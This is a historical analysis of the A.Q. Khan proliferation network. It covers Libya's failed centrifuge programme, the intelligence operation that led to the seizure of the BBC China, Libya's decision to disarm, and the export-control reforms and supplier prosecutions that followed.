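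| Item | Position at the end of 2003 |
|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines and components for 200 more; three cascades started, none finished |
| 10,000 P-2 centrifuges | Two samples and large quantities of components, but no rotating parts |
| Supporting equipment for the P-2 plant | Some had arrived; the gas-handling equipment had not |
| 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes |
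| A plant to make more of the gas | Conversion modules that could not produce it |
| Workshop 1001 | Machine tools delivered |
| Weapon documents | Received in 2001 or 2002; Libya says it did nothing with them |

The officials' claim is not credible. Without rotors the P-2 parts could not enrich anything, and the only known attempt to make the steel rotors for Libya had failed. The supply of gas was another obstacle. IAEA samples showed that the gas was natural or depleted uranium, not enriched uranium as the Malaysian police had described it. Even if a plant had recovered all the uranium-235 in two tonnes of the gas, it would have obtained less than ten kilograms, and the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb is 25 kilograms. Libya had ample ore concentrate but no means of converting it to gas.

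Albright and Hinderstein's estimate is consistent with the inventory because it is a forecast of what Libya might have done with several more years of help. The network had promised technical support for assembling and running the plant, but Libya would still have needed a source of good rotors, far more gas, and engineers who could make thousands of machines run together. Libya's record with the simpler P-1 gives little reason to expect that it would have managed this by 2008 or 2009.

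The first machines came in 1997, but Libyan engineers did not successfully test one until October 2000. (In 2004 the IAEA dated the first successful high-speed tests to 2002.) They then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. The 20 complete machines were enough for either of the two smaller cascades but not for both, and the 200 extra sets had come from the supplier country without rotors or magnets. In April 2002, before any of the three cascades was finished, officials moved the equipment to another site for security reasons, which delayed the work.

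Lack of tacit knowledge explains part of this slow progress. Libya had full sets of drawings for both centrifuges on two compact disks, with instructions for assembly and testing. The network also arranged training on several continents in subjects such as welding, gas handling and quality control, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use a lathe. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer* describes extensive technical training and centrifuge data provided by one Swiss family. Yet Libya told the IAEA that its engineers received no practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. They could study every component without knowing how to balance a machine or what to do when one began to shake. Inspectors found the remains of crashed rotors at the test site.

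An experienced teacher was not enough either, since the European expert had worked with Libyan technicians for about a decade without producing a working centrifuge. Libya also lacked the engineers, workshops and steady administration for such a project, as the official who met Khan in 1984 had thought. The conversion modules had arrived without instructions for assembly or operation, and most of them stayed in storage until 1998. Responsibility for the nuclear programme passed between government bodies several times. When the IAEA wanted to count the drums of uranium ore concentrate in 2004, Libya needed months to rearrange them, partly because it did not have the right equipment. These facts are all indirect evidence of weak state capacity.

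Libya achieved much less than Iran or North Korea, although it bought far more from the network. Iran started from similar drawings and also struggled to build reliable P-1 centrifuges in the 1990s, but it had workshops that could make the parts and engineers who kept working on the problem.

In January 2004 inspectors found the P-2 components still in unopened boxes, but this is weak evidence that Libya's engineers did not know what to do with them. The parts had begun to arrive in large numbers only in December 2002, and there was little point in unpacking them without rotors. The missing rotors were the network's failure as much as Libya's. Libya had ordered a complete plant because it could not build one itself, so it depended on the network to deliver every part, and Khan had not found a way to supply the rotors, which were the hardest part.

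### The weapon documents

Late in 2001 or early in 2002, the network gave Libya documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein trace the information to China, which had apparently passed it to Pakistan in the early 1980s. Libya handed over the documents after renouncing its nuclear weapons program, and the IAEA has since kept them under seal outside the country.

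Libyan officials said they had never acted on the documents or even checked whether they were genuine. The IAEA called this surprising in 2004, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Inspectors visited universities, factories and missile workshops and interviewed the staff, and by 2008 they had found no sign of weapons work and had concluded that Libya could not design or make the components. Officials may have put the papers aside until they had uranium to use in a weapon, which was still years away at best.

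### The price and the missing goods

Press reports usually give the price of the Libyan deal as $100 million, but it is unclear what that sum covers. Fox News' *Energy Dept. Displays Libyan Nuke Equipment* quotes a White House official, Jim Wilkinson, who said that Libya had paid at least that much but admitted that the government did not have a complete picture of the network's finances. The Los Angeles Times reported an estimate of "about $100 million" that same week. Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004) gives the sum as a minimum for a deal made in the 1990s, and Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* gives it as the value of a 1997 order, placed three years before Libya asked for thousands of P-2s.

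At least three of these reports go back to American officials speaking in March 2004, so they do not confirm one another. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report does not include a total. The known costs of individual orders do not establish the total either. At its official valuation, the South African equipment would account for a third of $100 million, and SCOPE's order for little more than 3 percent. Libya also paid for some goods that never arrived, including, according to Tahir, pipes for Workshop 1001 that a middleman failed to obtain in South Africa.

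Some of the goods Libya ordered were still missing in 2004, and officials in Washington feared that another buyer had them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*. Albright and Hinderstein raised the same possibility in 2005, and the equipment left in Dubai was a precedent.

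## The seizure of the BBC China and the exposure of the network

American and British intelligence officers were already watching the Khan network when Libya ordered an enrichment plant from it in 2000. They kept watching for three years while parts, uranium gas and weapon documents reached Libya. In October 2003 they had a cargo ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port.

### Inside the network

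According to Albright and Hinderstein, Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges but did little to stop it. Gordon Corera, a BBC correspondent who wrote a book about Khan, blames Europe for much of this failure. In the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), he said that European authorities monitored the phones and order books of Khan's suppliers but did not notice that the suppliers had found customers besides Pakistan.

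The CIA and Britain's MI6 began to target these businessmen in the late 1990s. In April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, reported from incomplete intelligence that enrichment equipment was going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and linked the trade to Khan. By March 2002 the committee knew that he was working through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. The Malaysian factory, SCOPE, did not ship its first parts until that December.

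George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in 2004 that spies had penetrated the network through a series of operations over several years. Tobey (2017) recounts in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that they had identified its front companies, agents, finances and factories. By 2003 the agencies had informants inside the network, according to RUSI. Jim Lawler, a former CIA case officer, says in Spyscape's *Special Relationships, Part 3* that the two services had perhaps not worked together so closely since the Second World War. Tenet often briefed only the president on their progress.

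### Why they waited

Tenet defended the delay in his memoir. An agency that acts on its first piece of evidence may catch one supplier but warn the others, who can then rebuild. He wanted to remove the network "root and branch". British officials also hoped to learn more about the nuclear programmes of Khan's other customers.

The agencies also had no obvious way to stop Khan. According to Corera, American and British officials argued at length about how to do it, and considered but rejected sabotaging plants in Malaysia. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda after the September 2001 attacks. The approaching war in Iraq took up much of the officials' attention.

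So the wait was partly a strategy and partly a lack of options. Tenet stresses the strategy in his account, as one would expect, since he was responsible for it. Tobey, who served on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, relies heavily on that account, although he also interviewed nine former officials. By January 2003, the Joint Intelligence Committee was particularly worried about the progress Libya might make with the network's help.

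### From Malaysia to Taranto

In late August 2003 the two services received a tip that a Malaysian factory affiliated with Khan was sending nuclear equipment to Tripoli, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Deal to Disarm Kadafi* (2005). This was SCOPE's fourth shipment. A former official told the newspaper that covert operatives watched five containers being loaded in Kuala Lumpur and that a satellite tracked the ship to Dubai. Agents there saw Khan's associates unload the crates and, a few days later, load them onto the German-owned BBC China.

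A seizure would warn Khan, so the Americans approached President Musharraf first. On 24 September Bush met him in New York and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet told Musharraf that Khan had stolen Pakistan's secrets and sold them, and showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Tobey explains that in Pakistan, accusing Khan of betraying the country would damage him more than accusing him of spreading nuclear technology. Musharraf thanked Tenet and said he would take care of it.

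On 4 October, after the BBC China had passed through the Suez Canal, its captain received a radio message ordering him to the southern Italian port of Taranto. (Tobey dates the diversion to 3 October.) Italy and Germany, where the ship's owners were based, had agreed to the operation. According to one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge components, which the shipping papers listed as "used machine parts".

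The officials reportedly missed some Turkish-made parts, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya. Tobey and the Los Angeles Times mention only the five containers. If the officials did work from a list of container numbers, that would explain why they missed the parts, because their information came from watching one factory in Malaysia. Goods from the network's Turkish workshops would not have been on the list, even though they went through the same port and, on this voyage, were on the same ship.

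### Did the seizure make Libya disarm?

John Bolton, then the US State Department's senior arms control official, said in 2004 that the seizure had played "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. But Libya had opened the talks in March 2003, more than six months before the seizure, when Saif al-Islam, a son of the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi, and Musa Kusa, the head of external intelligence, approached MI6 and offered to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons.

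The talks then went slowly. In April Kusa told Stephen Kappes, the senior CIA officer leading the American side, that Libya had violated almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but he would not discuss verification. In early September Qaddafi received Kappes in Tripoli and said he wanted to "clean the file", but became agitated at the mention of inspections. He would consider "visits" by technical experts, and left Kusa to work out the details. The two sides still had not agreed on how to proceed when the BBC China sailed.

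On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure, and the Libyans agreed to admit American and British experts from 19 October. They said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. This is possible, since the order dated from 2000 and Qaddafi had told few officials about the negotiations. But the goods left Malaysia some five months after Libya's first approach, and nobody in Tripoli had cancelled the order.

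When the experts left at the end of October, they knew that the Libyans were still withholding information, especially about nuclear work. Kappes confronted the Libyans with further evidence in late November. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and to having weapon design documents from Khan. Libya announced its decision on 19 December, after a long meeting in London and a telephone call from the British prime minister, Tony Blair, to Qaddafi.

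A senior British official who took part told the Los Angeles Times that the ship was "another nail in the coffin" but that "one can overplay the significance". He thought Libya had already strongly hinted at a nuclear programme and intended to give it up. A senior American official recalled that before the seizure the Libyans were "coy" and did not admit to any such programme. Both accounts could be right, since Libya could have hinted at a programme without admitting to it. Libya was already talking before the seizure, but the seizure probably explains why experts got into the country in October instead of later or not at all.

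#### Force, sanctions and diplomacy

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited force for Libya's decision. Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement only days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. But the capture came on 13 December, a day after the second visit ended, so it cannot have prompted the admissions made during that visit. Robert Joseph, who led the American side in London on 16 December, sensed that the capture weighed on the Libyans. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a scholarly chapter on Libya's decision, argues that it instead made Qaddafi hesitate until he received another telephone call.

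The invasion of Iraq is a more plausible explanation for Libya's decision to disarm than the capture. Saif al-Islam's objection that Libya began negotiating before the war is true but not very convincing, because Libya made its approach in the same month as the invasion, when it was widely expected. A better objection is that American threats were not new. Libya continued its nuclear work for 17 years after the United States bombed it in 1986.

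Others stress money. Qaddafi probably decided he needed Western contracts and markets more than the weapons, according to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*. Libyan officials told a European diplomat that nuclear weapons were too expensive, both in themselves and in the sanctions they brought. Kappes thought Libya wanted foreign investment in its decrepit oil industry and access to Western education.

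The timing of the sanctions supports this explanation. Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons in 1999 in exchange for sanctions relief, but the Clinton administration wanted the Lockerbie bombing settled first. Libya eventually accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the victims' relatives. The UN Security Council formally lifted its sanctions in September 2003, but the United States abstained and kept its own, citing Libya's weapons programmes among its reasons, as Arms Control Today reported. By that autumn the weapons were one of the main remaining obstacles to normal trade with the United States. But sanctions alone had not been enough to end the nuclear programme before. Libya placed its largest order with Khan in 2000, when it was already trying to improve relations with the West, so Qaddafi may have hoped to restore trade while still acquiring the bomb.

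A third explanation, in *They Will Laugh at Us*, is that a government that gives in to a threat needs some assurance that it will not be punished anyway. Until 1998, the chapter argues, Qaddafi correctly believed that the United States wanted to overthrow him, which left nothing to negotiate. After that, he doubted that a confession would protect him. He had changed his mind by December 2003 because he had been able to settle Lockerbie and the weapons separately, secrecy had kept American and Israeli opponents of a deal out of the talks, and the British and Americans had shown him how much they already knew. The Libyans consistently admitted only what the other side had already discovered, so each disclosure of intelligence made the next admission less dangerous.

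This explains the slow pace of the confessions better than fear or money does. It also gives the seizure a role, since the ship was evidence the Libyans could not deny. Saif al-Islam later said that the Americans' discretion about the seizure convinced his father that they did not mean to humiliate him. But the evidence for what Qaddafi believed is thin, consisting largely of later statements by him, his son and his officials. Nobody knows what became of Libya's government records after the civil war of 2011.

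That year Libya's interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that Qaddafi had never declared. The American and British experts had apparently not known about them. This fits the pattern of Qaddafi admitting only what was already known, and suggests that he was less committed to disarming than the announcement implied.

Economic need and the wish to end Libya's isolation probably led Qaddafi to negotiate, and the Iraq war may have hurried him. The seizure of the BBC China made it much harder to leave the nuclear programme out of the deal.

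### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, four months before the BBC China sailed. Its members agree to help one another stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods. It began with 11 countries, including Germany and Italy. It is voluntary, has no budget or staff of its own and gives governments no new legal powers.

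The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) came from an awkward case in December 2002. Spanish special forces boarded the So San, an unflagged ship from North Korea, and found 15 Scud missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*. Yemen claimed the missiles, and the United States allowed the delivery. The seizure of the BBC China's cargo therefore looked like the success the new initiative needed. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment.

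John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, disagreed. He told Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier work against Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was in the spirit of the PSI but not a PSI operation. Tenet wrote in his memoir that it had "almost nothing to do with that program".

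The administration partly retreated on 31 May 2005, when Rice, by then secretary of state, said only that the PSI had provided a "framework for action". Four days earlier she had claimed the interdiction as a PSI success and wrongly said that the cargo came from North Korea. But in July 2006 Robert Joseph again used the ship as his example of what the PSI could do, according to Arms Control Today (2006).

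The disagreement is partly about what counts as a PSI success. Boese (2008), in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, reports that an American official defined it as stopping "anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that definition, any seizure by a member after May 2003 counts, whether or not the initiative contributed to it.

Accounts differ on whether the seizure depended on the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Kappes, who was close to the operation, credits the PSI with making it possible to bring the ship into harbour. Tobey thinks the seizure would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway, but that Germany and Italy's existing commitment to such cooperation made it easier. Tobey's view is more plausible, because Germany had stopped suspicious cargoes before the PSI existed and the essential information came from an intelligence operation that began several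 years before the initiative. The commitment, made a few months earlier, may still have saved time while the ship was at sea.

### Who exposed the network?

The governments involved kept the seizure of the BBC China in October 2003 secret, so it could not have revealed the network to the public that month. American officials were discussing it openly only by the end of December, after Libya's announcement. The intelligence agencies had known about the network for at least three years, and Tenet had shown Musharraf the evidence more than a week before the ship reached Taranto.

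The IAEA was meanwhile investigating Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2003 Trevor Edwards, a British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, recognised the centrifuges at Natanz. According to Corera, they matched the old Urenco models to the millimetre. In September the agency's board asked all countries to help explain where Iran's equipment had come from, which Albright and Hinderstein describe as diplomatic code for Pakistan. Iran disclosed its foreign suppliers the following month. The investigation had begun independently of the BBC China seizure and would have led to Khan without it, though perhaps more slowly.

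The seizure gave the Americans and British physical evidence. An intelligence report is hard to show to a foreign government without endangering the person who supplied it, and many governments had reason to distrust such reports after the failure to find Saddam Hussein's weapons. With the crates, the Americans and British could show what they knew without revealing some of their sources. In November they used the cargo to persuade the Malaysian authorities to investigate SCOPE.

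Libya's disclosures after December exposed far more of the network than the seized crates could. Libyan officials handed over documents and equipment and described their dealings with the network. If the seizure helped bring about those disclosures, it also contributed indirectly to the network's exposure. The Arms Control Association concludes that Khan's own clients caused his downfall.

### Khan's confession and pardon

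Two days after the seizure, Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, took stronger evidence to Musharraf in Islamabad. Pakistan still moved slowly. In December, its foreign ministry conceded that individuals might have helped Iran. Asked about transfers to Libya on 6 January 2004, the information minister answered, "This is total madness."

Later that month Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf. By his own account, Powell warned that the United States would go public within a few weeks and said Musharraf should deal with the matter before then. Pakistan soon took Khan into custody. On 4 February Khan apologised on national television, saying that an investigation had confirmed the allegations and that no official had authorised the sales. The next day Musharraf pardoned him conditionally and placed him under house arrest, but did not mention confiscating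 the money Khan had made.

The pardon suited both men. Putting a national hero on trial would have been dangerous for Musharraf and might have revealed what other officials knew. According to Corera, people thought Khan had smuggled evidence against some of those officials out of the country to protect himself. Washington did not object to the pardon. A State Department spokesman said it was not for the United States to judge it, and in March Powell announced that Pakistan would become a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes military cooperation easier. As in the 1980s, American officials put Pakistan's help in a war on its border ahead of punishing its nuclear dealings.

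Because of this bargain, neither the IAEA nor the CIA could question Khan in person, though the IAEA could send him written questions. According to Corera, their questions went through Pakistan's intelligence agency, which also returned the answers. The agency had its own reasons to hide what Pakistani officials had known, yet it controlled the evidence from the most important witness.

### Was the state involved?

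Musharraf's government had suspected Khan for years. Investigators looked into allegations against him in 2000, and the main intelligence service raided an aircraft he had chartered to fly to North Korea, but found nothing. In 2001 Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory, later explaining that he wanted to stop Khan from passing on more secrets. These steps suggest at least some officials opposed the sales. They also show the government knew enough to act against Khan about three years before it arrested him. Between his removal and his arrest, Khan continued to supply Libya through Dubai.

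Official involvement in Khan's deals probably varied by customer. Corera told the Carnegie Council that he thought Khan was on the whole acting alone, but that officials had a fairly good idea of what he was trading with North Korea. Khan was competing with a rival Pakistani agency to develop missiles, and his superiors may have told him to do whatever was necessary without asking what he gave North Korea in return. If they did, they were responsible for the result, even if nobody ordered the export of a centrifuge.

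Private businessmen seem to have mattered more than Khan or his government in the 1987 deal with Iran. According to Corera, Khan was not at the meeting in Dubai and received less than a quarter of the money. Corera thinks European middlemen largely drove the sale. The Libyan deal, with its contract factories and invoices, looks even more like private business. But the Pakistani state had earlier ties to Libya. From about 1973 to 1979, Libya gave Pakistan's nuclear programme between $100 million and $500 million in return for "full access", but seems to have received only some training, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*.

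Nobody has published an order from a Pakistani government to sell centrifuges to any of the three countries. But Khan's claim that he acted entirely alone is hard to believe, because he made it as part of a deal that protected him and his superiors. The evidence of official knowledge is strongest for North Korea, because of the missile trade.

### What the waiting cost

Tobey writes that the CIA tried to resolve its dilemma by watching Khan so closely that he could pose little danger. However, Libya received the weapon documents and nearly all its P-2 parts after 2000, by which time the agencies had partly penetrated the network.

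The agencies' view of the network was also incomplete. The experts who arrived in January 2004 to remove the equipment found much more than the United States had imagined. Tenet recalled that the CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but that the Libyans, when confronted, said they had thought the price was $200 million. Towards the end, the agencies overheard the network's businessmen talking about another customer, whom the agencies had still not identified with certainty in 2006.

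But waiting revealed the factory in Malaysia, the route through Dubai and many of the people involved. It also gave the Americans the documents that Tenet showed Musharraf and the evidence that Kappes used to confront the Libyans. An early raid on a single workshop would probably have achieved less, because the network could have moved the order elsewhere. The equipment that got through did little lasting harm, because Libya could not use it without rotors and gave it up within a few months. In January 2004 an American military aircraft removed 55,000 pounds of the most sensitive items, and in March a freighter took more than 1,000 tons.

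That outcome owed a good deal to luck. The agencies did not know in 2000 that the network would fail to make the rotors, or that Libya would offer to negotiate in 2003. A more capable customer could have had a working plant by then.

The information that Khan's associates sold or copied in those years did more lasting damage. In 2002, while the agencies were watching, members of the network in Dubai began copying the centrifuge designs onto compact discs. The agencies could track a container between ports and have it taken off a ship, but discs were easy to copy and carry away unnoticed. In 2006 Corera still did not know where the copies had gone.

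## Rules, prosecutions and procurement after 2004

On 11 February 2004, a week after Khan's televised confession, George W. Bush proposed several changes to the rules that Khan's network had evaded. Governments adopted some of them within months but could not agree on others, including a ban on selling enrichment technology to any state that did not already have it. Meanwhile, police in several countries were arresting Khan's suppliers.

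### Export laws for every country

Malaysian law did not control the centrifuge parts that SCOPE made, and Malaysia had never agreed to follow the NSG's guidelines. The UN Security Council tried to close this gap with Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution binds every member state because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, according to *Transfer controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). States must have effective export controls and make it a crime to help non-state actors (people and groups acting without a government's authority) obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

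Albright and Hinderstein welcomed the resolution as a partial remedy for the NSG's limited membership, but they expected uneven results. Many governments would need a lot of help to write and enforce such laws. Some developing countries also thought that obligations of this kind should come from a negotiated treaty.

By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report on their measures and 157 had named an official contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United Nations counts eight states that have never reported. But a first report gives the Council only a government's own account of what it has done, and a government with weak controls can file one too.

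The committee that oversees the resolution has little capacity to check compliance. It is supposed to have nine experts but had only six in March 2026. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants to give them more freedom. The United States also complains that one Council member's opposition has kept the experts away from regional meetings. The committee must complete a full review by December 2027.

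The laws of the countries that Khan's associates used are better evidence of change. The United Arab Emirates adopted an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The Khan affair had embarrassed both governments, and both wanted good trade relations with the United States, so the resolution was probably only one of their reasons. A factory like SCOPE would now need a Malaysian licence to export centrifuge parts. Customs officers would still have to recognise the parts, which Malaysia's nuclear specialists could not do from photographs in 2004.

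### Goods on no list

The NSG's catch-all clause dealt with a different weakness by covering unlisted goods. In Vienna in March 2004, members confirmed their agreement on a European Union proposal to add the clause to the dual-use guidelines, according to the US government's USINFO (2004). The group adopted it at its annual meeting in Göteborg, Sweden, in May. Members also agreed to look harder at goods whose specifications fall just short of the controlled level.

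The clause would have helped the Dutch in 1976, when Van Doorne shipped steel tubes to Pakistan despite official warnings. The ministry could have used it to require a licence for the order because of its own suspicions.

The catch-all clause is still in force as paragraph 5 of the dual-use guidelines (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Several members, including the United States, had such a rule before 2004. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(5) Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies* (2024) judges that Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, among others, have effective list and catch-all controls. These are mostly rich countries with experienced licensing offices, whereas the weak enforcers in Khan's time were Turkey and South Africa.

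Officials also need information to recognize a suspicious order. In 2005 NSG members told one another which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, and they did not routinely tell the IAEA about either. Albright and Hinderstein wanted them to share both. Approved sales can be just as revealing, because a series of harmless-looking orders from different countries may all be for an enrichment plant, as Pakistan's inverter orders were in 1978.

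Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted to replace the voluntary system with a binding treaty on nuclear exports. In the version that Albright and Hinderstein sketched, an international body would have checked each country's export laws and the exports it declared, and investigated illegal purchases. Governments have never negotiated such a treaty.

### Sites that governments do not declare

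Iran and Libya had both hidden centrifuge work from inspectors whose main job was to check the material a government declared. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access, but accepting it is voluntary. Bush wanted NSG members to supply nuclear goods only to countries that had accepted it.

The proposal failed at Göteborg, where all 40 members had to agree. Arms Control Today reported that Argentina and Brazil, which had no Additional Protocols themselves, had reservations, and that Russia wanted to limit the condition to exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Albright and Hinderstein expected agreement in 2005, but the group did not reach one that year. In 2011 it adopted a condition for enrichment and reprocessing exports, close to what Russia had wanted, with an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil.

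Many governments have accepted the protocol anyway. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements on 30 June 2025. Some recent additions matter little for proliferation. For example, in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna welcomed the entry into force of a protocol for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which has no nuclear industry.

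The Additional Protocol can be effective when a government wants inspectors to believe it, as Libya's did. Libya applied the protocol from December 2003, and by September 2008 inspectors had used it for eight extra visits, with full cooperation each time. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but stopped applying it in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. North Korea has never had one. Refusing the protocol attracts attention, but it also keeps inspectors away from the places they most want to see.

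Another gap in the protocol bears directly on smuggling. Governments must report exports of specifically nuclear equipment to the IAEA, but a government has nothing to report when a smuggler declares centrifuge parts as oil and gas equipment. Albright and Hinderstein thought reports on dual-use goods would be more useful, because covert buyers often obtain real licences for these goods by giving a false use. The IAEA could then compare many of these licences and notice a pattern. States still have no general duty to report dual-use exports to the IAEA.

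### Pakistan's own law

Before 2004 Pakistan controlled nuclear exports through government orders that contradicted one another. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* describes a July 1998 order that banned all exports of nuclear material, and later orders that explained how to get a licence to export enriched uranium. One official at the Export Promotion Bureau could waive the rules for any enterprise, apparently without an audit.

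In September 2004 Pakistan's parliament passed a law controlling exports related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems. Offenders can face up to 14 years in prison, a fine of 5 million rupees (about $86,500 at the time) and the loss of all their property. The law also provided for licensing and an oversight board, and required exporters to keep records. Japanese officials supplied translations of their own rules as a model. Pakistan published control lists in 2005 and set up a licensing office in its foreign ministry in 2007. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply the law to the weapons laboratories.

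A stricter licensing law would not have stopped Khan, because nobody was allowed to inspect his shipments. Lin writes that Khan does not seem to have used the loopholes in the old rules, because he did not need them. An aide to Musharraf said that Khan "had a complete blank check". Pakistan's foreign minister said that the new law would not apply to past acts, so it could not be used to punish him either.

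### What happened to the suppliers

By early 2005 ten countries were pursuing cases connected with the network, but the best-known suppliers spent little time in prison after conviction.

| Person | Part in the Libyan order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Urs Tinner | Swiss consultant at SCOPE | 50 months in prison (2012), already served |
| Marco Tinner | Urs's brother, convicted in the same case | 41 months in prison (2012), already served |
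| Friedrich Tinner | Their father, an engineer and old associate of Khan | 24 months, suspended (2012) |
| Gotthard Lerch | German engineer accused of seeking centrifuge parts in South Africa | Five and a half years (Germany, 2008), with credit for earlier custody |
| Gerhard Wisser | German owner of Krisch Engineering in South Africa | 18 years, suspended (South Africa, 2007) |
| Johan Meyer | Head of Tradefin, which built the gas-handling system | Prosecutors dropped the charges and he gave evidence |
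| B.S.A. Tahir | Organiser and "money man" in Dubai | Malaysia held him without trial from 2004 to 2008 |

Police in Pakistan detained many people, but prosecutors had charged none of them by early 2005. A court ended Khan's house arrest in 2009, and he died in 2021 without standing trial.

The cases moved slowly because the network spanned many countries. A German accused of ordering parts in South Africa for Libya, through Dubai, left evidence in four places, and Albright and Hinderstein found that some prosecutors did not know what investigators abroad had learned about their own citizens. They also suspected that early publicity about the BBC China had warned members of the network, some of whom destroyed evidence. Foreign investigators also could not question Khan in person.

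Secret intelligence also complicated prosecutions. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence that the defence had not received, and prosecutors had to begin again in Stuttgart. He then confessed as part of an agreement with the court. Wisser also made a plea agreement. Such agreements gave the authorities a conviction and some information without a long public trial, in exchange for a lighter sentence.

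#### The Tinner files

The Swiss case was the most troubled. German police arrested Urs Tinner in October 2004, and he later spent about four years in custody while Swiss investigators prepared a case. In May 2008 the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced that the government had destroyed the files, thought to be about 30,000 documents, to keep them from a terrorist organisation or an unauthorised state.

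Critics suspected that the Swiss government had destroyed the files to protect the United States. Urs Tinner said he had helped to end Libya's nuclear programme, and newspapers reported that he had worked for the CIA. If so, the files might have embarrassed the United States, and many people in Switzerland believed that the Americans had pressed for their destruction. Dick Marty, a member of the Swiss senate, asked why the government had not simply kept the papers secret.

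Couchepin's stated worry was reasonable, since the network had been circulating weapon designs, but it explains the destruction of the designs much better than the destruction of everything else. A government that only wanted to protect the designs could have removed them and left prosecutors the letters, invoices and bank records. American pressure, or a wish to avoid a public argument about the CIA, would explain why the government destroyed those too, though neither is proven.

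The loss of the files weakened the prosecutors' case. In 2012 they used a shortened procedure in which the Tinners admitted the main charges, so the court did not have to examine the CIA's role. The sons' sentences almost exactly matched the time they had already spent in custody, which suggests that the court and both sides wanted the matter closed. If Urs Tinner was an informant, a light sentence may also have been fair, because he had helped to expose the network.

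### The surviving designs

Destroying the files in Switzerland did not eliminate the copies that members of the network had been making on compact discs since 2002. In September 2008, four months after Couchepin's announcement, the IAEA warned in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Some of it concerned nuclear weapon design, which the agency found "more disturbing" than the centrifuge material.

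Albright and Hinderstein regarded the network's library of designs and manufacturing manuals as the key to its success, and feared that the library could form the core of another network. Sending a controlled drawing abroad normally requires a licence, but that rule is hard to enforce when the drawing is a computer file.

Libya's failure showed that a buyer needs much more than drawings, so the copies are most dangerous if held by a government that already has a capable industry. Nobody has publicly traced a new enrichment programme to the copies, which is mildly reassuring, but outsiders took some 15 years to confirm that Iran had bought its first drawings from Khan's associates.

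### Pakistan's buyers after Khan

Pakistan itself continued to buy equipment with nuclear uses. On 1 January 2004, a month before Khan's confession, American agents arrested Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman based in Cape Town, when he arrived in Denver. He had arranged to buy 200 triggered spark gaps, fast electrical switches that hospitals use in machines for breaking up kidney stones but that can also be used in nuclear weapons.

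As in earlier cases, the paperwork for the order listed a false end user, here a hospital in South Africa, to which an American firm could send the switches without a licence. Karni meant to forward them to Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad. An informant had alerted the American authorities, who disabled a first batch of switches, let it ship and tracked it to Pakistan. In August 2005 a judge sentenced Karni to three years in prison, twice what his lawyers had asked for, to "send a message". Humayun Khan never stood trial in the United States, so no court has established who would have used the switches.

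Karni's order shows that people in Pakistan could obtain nuclear-related goods through traders outside A.Q. Khan's organisation more than two years after Khan had lost control of his laboratory. Because Karni placed the order in 2003, it is not evidence of whether the 2004 reforms worked.

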